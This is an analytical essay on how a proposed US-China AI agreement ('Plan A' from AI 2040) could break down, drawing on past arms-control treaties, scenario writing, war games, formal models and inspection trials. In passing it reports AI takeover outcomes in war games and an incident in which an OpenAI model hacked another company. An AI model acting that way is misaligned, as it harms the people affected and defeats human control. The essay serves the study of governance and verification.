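A collapse would favour the United States if the two sides then destroyed each other's new data centres, and China if they didn't. The destruction would restore the United States' old advantage in compute, though China would keep the algorithms and probably much of what it had learned about making chips.

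Davidson thinks China's industrial strength means it could well win a race that followed a collapse, and he fears that the result would be a single global dictator. He still believes that Plan A would reduce the risk of AI taking over by much more than it raised the risk of such a dictatorship. On the general problem of collapse, Kokotajlo argues that the economic cost of a breakdown increases every year. This gives a government that mainly wants its country to be rich a good reason to stay in the agreement, but it may not persuade one that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival.

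The shift in compute would also change who wins disputes. If "bargaining clout" meant a country's share of compute, the United States could have imposed the 2031 ban on continual learning alone. By 2040 no country would have a majority, though the United States and China could together outvote everyone else. Compute is only one source of influence, but if power decided disputes, the outcomes would change as power shifted, and each government would know in advance which way it was shifting.

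China might never sign an agreement. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably don't take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as they hold both views. They might change their minds after a frightening incident, or if they concluded America's advantage in chips would keep them behind. The critic doubts China will fall behind, and notes that it already leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots.

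One of the scenario's writers conceded that the group's explanation of why China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, but argued that the United States would then want one more. The country that is behind, as China is in *AI 2027*, therefore usually has the stronger reason to negotiate, but a deal requires both countries to be willing at the same time.

China may also want something different from AI. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher testifying to a US House committee, said that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI throughout the economy, not to build AGI. If so, they would lose little by accepting a ban on superintelligence, and Plan A would let them continue spreading ordinary AI. But they might not think it worth admitting foreign inspectors to protect against something they didn't expect.

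### Why earlier agreements ended

Past arms-control agreements show that secret cheating is only one of many ways for a deal to end.

| Agreement | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Large warships | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | Since 1961 | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against missiles | 1972–2002 | The United States left to build such defences |
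| INF Treaty | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | 1988–2019 | The United States accused Russia of cheating and left |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 | It expired on schedule |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty later expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 2015–2018, with American participation | A new US president withdrew |

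Six of these seven lasted longer than the eleven years Plan A needs, which is encouraging. But this is a selection of well-known agreements, and Coe and Vaynman stress that states rarely make such agreements. Warships and missiles also changed more slowly than AI does.

Washington and Moscow signed START I in July 1991, and it survived the collapse of the Soviet Union five months later. Its successor, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts how Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the warhead limits, but American inspectors could no longer check. An AI agreement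 could lose its inspections in the same way during a war over Taiwan. That loss would be much harder to live with, because a country can't secretly double its missile force in a few weeks but might advance that quickly in AI.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after an election changed its president. Donald Trump had campaigned against the deal, objecting that some limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. He withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the 3.67% the deal allowed.

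President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, which made it easier to abandon. But Senate approval gives only limited protection. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty, and George W. Bush withdrew from it without asking for another vote, after giving the required six months' notice. Davidson estimates that by 2033 an intelligence explosion could take a small fraction of that time, so an AI agreement would need to keep its physical controls in place until the notice period ended.

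An agreement can survive even if its supporters want different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage. Washington might likewise sign an AI deal to preserve its lead, while Beijing might sign it to catch up. Over eleven years, however, at least one of them would be disappointed.

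Japan's experience suggests that fixed shares can drive a country out of an agreement. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of its largest warships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan left after failing to win equality. China's share of compute in 2040 is in almost the same proportion to America's. China might see this as progress at first, but as an insult once it believed it could do better.

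The Antarctic Treaty has lasted since 1961 and gives its main members the unusually broad power to send observers to any station at any time. Britain and Argentina, which have overlapping claims in Antarctica, remained members while they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Antarctic stations differ from frontier data centres in that they contain few military secrets and breaking the treaty would bring little military advantage.

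### Elections, companies and surveillance

Plan A would have to survive American presidential elections and probably a change of leader in China, since Xi would turn 87 in 2040. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a public dividend supports the rest. Kokotajlo expects political factions to realign around new issues. One candidate might blame the deal for allowing so much automation, and another might promise faster growth without the deal. Kokotajlo says that in roughly two of the AI Futures Project's war games, a new administration lifted the limits and AI ended up taking over.

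The companies would have strong reasons to encourage such a candidate. The scenario predicts that the leading AI developers would oppose Plan A, which would force them to publish their most valuable secrets. Some technology companies have used arguments about China successfully before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, while winning large defence contracts. Alexandr Wang, who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. Under an agreement, companies could cite any chips that were unaccounted for as a reason to leave.

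Even a company that wants slower development may oppose helping China catch up. Anthropic has argued for tight export controls to keep America ahead, while Plan A would share the algorithms that make up part of that lead.

Public opinion could also help hold an agreement together. Kokotajlo says many Americans already want strict regulation of AI whatever other countries do. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to follow. One possible rule would make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. A law with support at home might survive the end of a treaty and give the two countries a better starting point for new talks.

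Surveillance is more likely than the details of compute limits to anger the public. The critic in the exchange with the AI Futures Project objects that governments could physically tap the data centres running most AI systems and read what people ask them. The plan protects some private use, but it reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalents for AI services that keep no record of what their users ask, and 100 million for services with weaker protection, compared with up to 100 billion for services without that guarantee. The ban on new open-weight models would remove one way of avoiding surveillance.

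One of the scenario's writers replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C or D, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. The writer added that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private use and no ban on open models, which would leave room to compromise with voters. Another reader was more pessimistic, saying the two governments could agree to drop the privacy rules. Neither would then have a reason to accuse the other of breaking the deal, so any resistance would have to come from courts, voters and companies at home.

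### Countries that stay outside or catch up

A deal between the United States and China would soon involve other countries. By 2040 in the scenario, the rest of the world has more compute than either of them. Kokotajlo expects the two to consult others from the start and, within a year or two, to bring in every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. He admits that the scenario skips over how those negotiations would go.

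Some countries might prefer to stay outside an agreement. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf states are already offering energy and money to attract AI developers, and a strict agreement would make such offers more appealing. Washington and Beijing could refuse to supply chips to countries that didn't join, but each might make exceptions for friendly countries. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Guancha.cn that third countries' technology choices had become an important part of America's AI competition with China. Each side would therefore have reason to suspect the other's exceptions.

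Plan A is designed to let countries that join catch up, but each new AI power would be another government that could object to a rule or leave. The critic also doubts that China would accept a Consortium in which democracies could outvote it. If China and the United States each had a veto instead, a country with its own frontier companies might see little reason to obey rules it couldn't change.

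China never joined the INF Treaty, and it built a large force of the kinds of missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. When the United States withdrew in 2019, its main complaint was that Russia had cheated, but American officials also cited China's missiles.

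## How failure paths are tested in advance

China's absence from the INF Treaty took decades to become a reason for leaving it. Members of an AI agreement may have less time to discover what they left out, so researchers look for gaps before anyone signs. They write detailed stories about an agreement, ask people to play the governments involved, build mathematical models and try to fool inspection equipment. Each method can find faults that the others miss, but none can reliably estimate how likely a real agreement is to fail.

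### Writing the story in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the method behind *AI 2040*. A writer takes a policy and tries to tell a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that no one could do better by acting differently, given what the others are doing. If a country in the story could gain by cheating but doesn't, the writer has to explain why or let it cheat.

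Some proposals fail early when they are written out as scenarios. A politician may promise to beat China to artificial general intelligence, but the scenario has to continue after the victory. If China is a year behind, Washington has to decide how to use its lead. It could attack Chinese projects, sell China access to the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, and each choice leads to a different outcome.

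Other proposals turn out to miss the main problem, such as a law that makes AI developers pay for any harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must either use an AI it distrusts or lose its lead to DeepCent, and the threat of a lawsuit barely affects that choice. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a law could still help against misuse.

The method also changed Plan A, which was meant to have the United States and China agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. The method showed that inspectors wouldn't have the technology to check the pause, so Plan A now includes an emergency programme to develop it earlier in the story. This also changed which policies Plan A recommends now.

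The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client can reasonably reject a bid without one, but a blueprint alone isn't enough to win the contract. A vivid story can also make its events seem more likely than they are. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about a 12% chance of coming true.

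Governments often write several scenarios instead of one. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It leaves out any new British policy, so officials can add one and see how it would do in each future. The Brussels think tank CFG also wrote several scenarios and asked independent experts to criticize them. Comparing futures can show that a policy works only in certain circumstances. A single long scenario is better for finding practical problems, such as inspection equipment that nobody has built.

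### A wise America and self-interested rivals

In *AI 2040*, America is wise "by narrative fiat", as Astral Codex Ten puts it, while other countries behave believably and try to thwart America when they have reason to. The story therefore tests whether Plan A could survive other countries' self-interest if Washington did everything right, but not whether Washington would do so.

The branch about a covert project is the clearest example. In it, China cheats as much as the writers think it could. They estimate that its covert project would need more than a decade, so the plan's legal projects have to deliver what the parties want within that time.

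That deadline depends on how the writers model AI progress. In the comments on thezvi's post, a reader asked how the model allowed for a secret project that rushed to develop a brainlike design. Another commenter replied that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute seem to be rare, and saw no clear reason to expect more of them under Plan A. But even rare breakthroughs become more likely over a long period. If the chance of one were 2% each year, it would be about 18% over a decade.

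Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to the scenario's selective optimism. The AI Futures Project paid him to criticize drafts and asked him to publish his remaining objections. Ngo argues that *AI 2040* is an optimistic forecast rather than a plain forecast or a recommendation, which makes it hard to tell what its writers want from what they merely consider realistic. For example, people in the story hand over much of their power to AI in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a mature science, and readers can't tell whether the writers think this is the best outcome or just the best one they could make believable. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover and advised removing all dates after the deal.

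The writers also had to choose where to be optimistic. They imagine an unusually wise American president but assume that the United States and China can't trust each other. Ngo thinks that domestic fears about AI could make both governments cautious, and that describing their relations as a race may help cause one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right. He said the group used the language of a race because policymakers in Washington already think that way.

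Friedman objects that a stress test can't simply assume the political change on which the policy depends. Plan A needs an American government that can direct private industry as firmly as China's does, and a Chinese government that accepts American-style auditing. Friedman is right that the scenario provides little evidence that either change will happen. But it can still show whether the plan would fail even with a wise American president, in which case working out how to elect one would not help.

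The question about equilibrium also has a weakness, because governments don't always pursue their national interest. One reader of the AI Futures Project's article pointed to President Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls. A personal insult from Xi might change American policy more than a shift in the balance of power. A writer who portrays every leader as rational will therefore miss some of the ways an agreement could collapse, and some of the ways rivals could avoid a conflict that theory predicts.

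### The authors' odds

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman reports that individual authors' estimates for Plan A range from 3% to 15%, and that their analysis puts the agreement's chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at 48%. In Kokotajlo's August interview with Lawfare, the host said that Kokotajlo had recently raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the default race, from 30% to 20%. The changes followed the incident in which an OpenAI model hacked another company.

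Kokotajlo also estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happened. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

If every catastrophe under Plan A followed a serious breakdown of the deal, a 15% chance of catastrophe and a 48% chance of breakdown would mean that about 31% of breakdowns end in catastrophe (0.15/0.48). Kokotajlo worries even more about regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake. If half of the 15% came from such mistakes, only about 16% of breakdowns would end in catastrophe.

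That estimate is surprisingly low for someone who thinks AIs built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on their owners. It could still be right if many breakdowns were mild, if the parties destroyed their new data centres, or if researchers had made AI much safer by then. The two estimates may also come from different people who define failure differently. But anyone who accepts both must believe most breakdowns would end fairly well.

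The forecasters have good records. Thezvi notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 description of 2026 was remarkably accurate, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another contributor, came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. These records support their forecasts of AI progress more than their forecasts of diplomacy, since no AI treaty exists and so nobody has a record of predicting how long one lasts.

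### Forty-three games of *Intelligence Rising*

A scenario's writer controls both sides, so the rival can use only tricks the writer thinks of. In a war game, other people play the rival and try to win. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he would like policymakers to test their AI plans this way as routinely as armed forces test theirs.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the largest published study of such games. It covers 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

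Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses two policy actions and decides how to use its researchers, without knowing what the others chose, and it can keep some of these decisions secret. A facilitator then works out the outcome, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

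In the games, teams repeatedly stole one another's models and research. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own work. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, and a single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and in a few, somebody used nuclear weapons.

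Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial AI resources cheated anyway. In one example, a company signed a treaty limiting its research and then continued the research in secret. Negotiators who think only about governments could overlook this kind of breach.

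Players did best when they recognized the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification. Hasty deals at the end often led to cyberattacks or fighting.

In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it. If we treat this as 40 independent trials, the true rate of waiting among similar players is probably below about 7%. But the game was about to end, and these players wouldn't have to live with the result.

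### Who sets the rules and who plays

Three facilitators designed and ran the games, then wrote the paper with a fourth person, who guided their discussion. Their findings rely heavily on memory, because they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper reports that cheating was common but not how many treaties the players signed or broke.

The rules also affected the results. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality and let companies pull ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually reacted too late. The private question about complying may also have encouraged cheating, because a player could start a covert project just by answering it. A real government would have to find chips, a building and staff who could keep a secret.

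Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that teams playing China tended to act more consistently than teams playing the United States and to take safety at least as seriously. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, one in Singapore and none in China. The players were mostly American or European, so the result shows how they imagine Chinese leaders. Even the Americans had trouble switching between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

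Most groups also knew more about AI than the public does. At least 39 games included somebody who worked in AI development or governance or was training to. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. It is a bad sign if even these players rarely cooperated, but they may also have expected a dangerous race and acted accordingly.

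Kokotajlo's favourite example of a useful war game also shows how an umpire can spoil one. When Japanese officers rehearsed their plan for the Battle of Midway in 1942, the officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet in one game. The others dismissed this because they thought the Americans didn't know the fleet was coming. According to the Japanese airman Mitsuo Fuchida, when American bombs sank two Japanese carriers in a rehearsal, the chief umpire reduced the number of hits and brought one of the ships back. Historians doubt parts of Fuchida's account, but any organizer with a stake in a plan could be tempted to change the results in this way.

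### RAND's crises and the AI Futures Project's games

RAND's exercises are shorter and more specialized. In its Day After AGI series, players act as the president's senior security advisers and recommend an American response to an AI crisis. RAND's Rich Girven reports that his team ran 52 two-hour exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios. Players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, so each exercise probably had about 13 players on average.

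Playing the same crisis with several groups can show whether a recommendation depends on who is playing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In another report in that series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) use a scenario called Viral Uplift to identify what the US government needs, including better ways to monitor the spread of dangerous AI. An agreement would need such monitoring too. But because the players all advise the US government, these exercises are better at revealing gaps in American preparations than at revealing how China might cheat.

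The AI Futures Project's games come closer to testing an agreement. Someone who played in two of them described the results online. In the first, the American president was competent, very worried about AI and determined to lead an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's leaders had these qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. The player thought China had much less leverage than the United States.

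This comparison suggests that Plan A depends heavily on having a wise American president, but one game of each kind isn't enough to be sure. The person playing the AI also draws its goals at random, so the AI may have been hostile in one game and friendly in the other. To separate the effect of leadership from luck, the organizers would have to give the AI the same goals in every game and play each version many times.

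### What formal models leave out

Formal models avoid some of these problems, because anyone can rerun the same equations, changing one assumption at a time. This can show which unknown quantity matters most, and therefore what researchers should try to measure. In Gan's model, for example, how long an agreement lasts depends far more on the cost of inspections than on the length of an AI takeoff.

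Researchers calibrate a model by choosing values that make it match what people already know or believe. When data are scarce, very different models can fit the data equally well. The follower in Gan's model, for example, would look the same during a race whether it copied the leader or did its own research at the same speed, and the difference would show only once the leader stopped.

Even plentiful data from a race might mislead people about how an agreement would work. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns observed under one policy may disappear under another, because people change their behaviour. Companies that publish little today might share more under a treaty, and spies might work harder. Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps, but a model that relies on it can't provide much independent support for the experts' views. Gan's model has this limitation because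 he took several important values from the AI Futures Project.

A sensitivity test checks whether a conclusion still holds when the inputs change. Many researchers change one input at a time, which can miss the combined effect of several moderate errors. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, an online article, recommends using software to generate thousands of scenarios, then looking for a policy that does reasonably well in almost all of them and that governments can adjust as they learn more.

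Running a model thousands of times can't reveal a factor that its equations leave out. For example, adjusting the numbers in a model without shared dangers could not have revealed the room for cooperation that Root found. Most models of the race also treat each country as a single decision-maker, so they can't represent a company secretly breaking a treaty, as one did in *Intelligence Rising*.

### Trying to fool the inspectors

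Researchers can test inspection equipment by asking one team to hide forbidden work and another to find it. Some trials should contain no violation, and the inspectors shouldn't know which, so that the organizers can measure false alarms as well as missed cheating. The organizers should also measure how much the inspectors learn about permitted work, since a government may reject even a very accurate device if it reveals the government's secrets.

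In a 2009 nuclear arms control exercise, Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection of warhead dismantling, using a dummy weapon. Norway played the country with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspectors, so each had to consider the problem from an unfamiliar side. American and Chinese engineers could swap roles in a similar way.

Much of the equipment for an AI agreement isn't ready for such a test. Friedman reports that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, work on physical inspections, large-scale monitoring and protection against leaks through equipment either hasn't started or isn't on track. In the scenario, the parties go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

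A hiding team's success shows engineers a fault to fix, but its failure shows only that this team didn't find a way through in the time it had. A government could spend far more on the problem, and by the 2030s it could use AI systems that are better at finding weaknesses than anyone on the test team, so engineers would have to keep repeating the tests while an agreement was in force.

### One clause put through every method

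Suppose negotiators draft this clause: "If one party suspects that a building contains undeclared chips, the other must admit inspectors within seven days." They could begin testing it with a scenario set in 2032, in which American satellites photograph new cooling equipment on a warehouse in China and Washington asks for an inspection.

If China is hiding 20,000 chips in the warehouse, it has a week to remove them before inspectors arrive and find an empty hall. At eight chips per server, that is 2,500 servers, or 50 truckloads of 50. If China isn't hiding chips but the warehouse contains military secrets, it might still refuse the inspection, as Iraq often did. The draft doesn't cover either case, so the negotiators let inspectors watch the exits as soon as they request an inspection, and add a penalty for refusing entry.

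A simple model can then show whether the new version is likely to deter cheating. Let *s* be the chance that foreign spies notice a secret site, and *q* the chance that inspectors find the chips after a request. The chance of catching a cheat is *s* × *q*. If a successful cheat gains G and one who gets caught loses L, cheating doesn't pay when

*s* × *q* > G/(G + L)

Nobody knows the right values, so the negotiators try every combination within a plausible range. In this example, *s* ranges from 30% to 70%. They guess that *q* is 10–50% under the original clause and 60–90% if inspectors watch the exits. The table gives the share of combinations in which cheating isn't worthwhile.

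| Version of the clause | Caught cheat loses twice the possible gain | Caught cheat loses four times the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Less than 1% | 24% |
| Inspectors watch the exits | 62% | 99% |

These percentages show that the negotiators should improve both the search and the penalty. They aren't probabilities that the clause will work, because some combinations may be much more likely than others. They also depend on the assumption that the other government will impose the penalty.

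A war game can test how China and the United States might handle a suspected secret stockpile of chips. Before each game, the Chinese team draws a card that shows whether a warehouse contains chips. The American team gets a satellite photograph of the warehouse and an uncertain intelligence report. The organizers record how often innocent teams refuse an inspection, and how often the accusers drop a penalty to save a trade deal. The teams then swap countries and play again.

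A dozen games might be enough to reveal an unexpected response, but measuring how well a change works takes many more. To tell reliably whether new wording had cut refusals from 40% to 20%, the organizers would need about 80 games with each version. The total would be nearly four times the number of games the *Intelligence Rising* study covered.

Finally, the negotiators can measure *q* instead of guessing it. One team hides old servers in a real building and tries to remove them after an inspection request, while another team watches the exits and searches. If the searchers succeed in five trials out of ten, the best estimate of *q* is 50%, which is worse than the negotiators assumed. Even with the heavier penalty, spies would then have to notice more than 40% of secret sites to make cheating unprofitable. After only ten trials, though, the true value of *q* could easily be anywhere from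 about 20% to 80%. If the success rate stayed the same over 100 trials, the range would narrow to about 40–60%, and the negotiators could rerun the model with the measured value.
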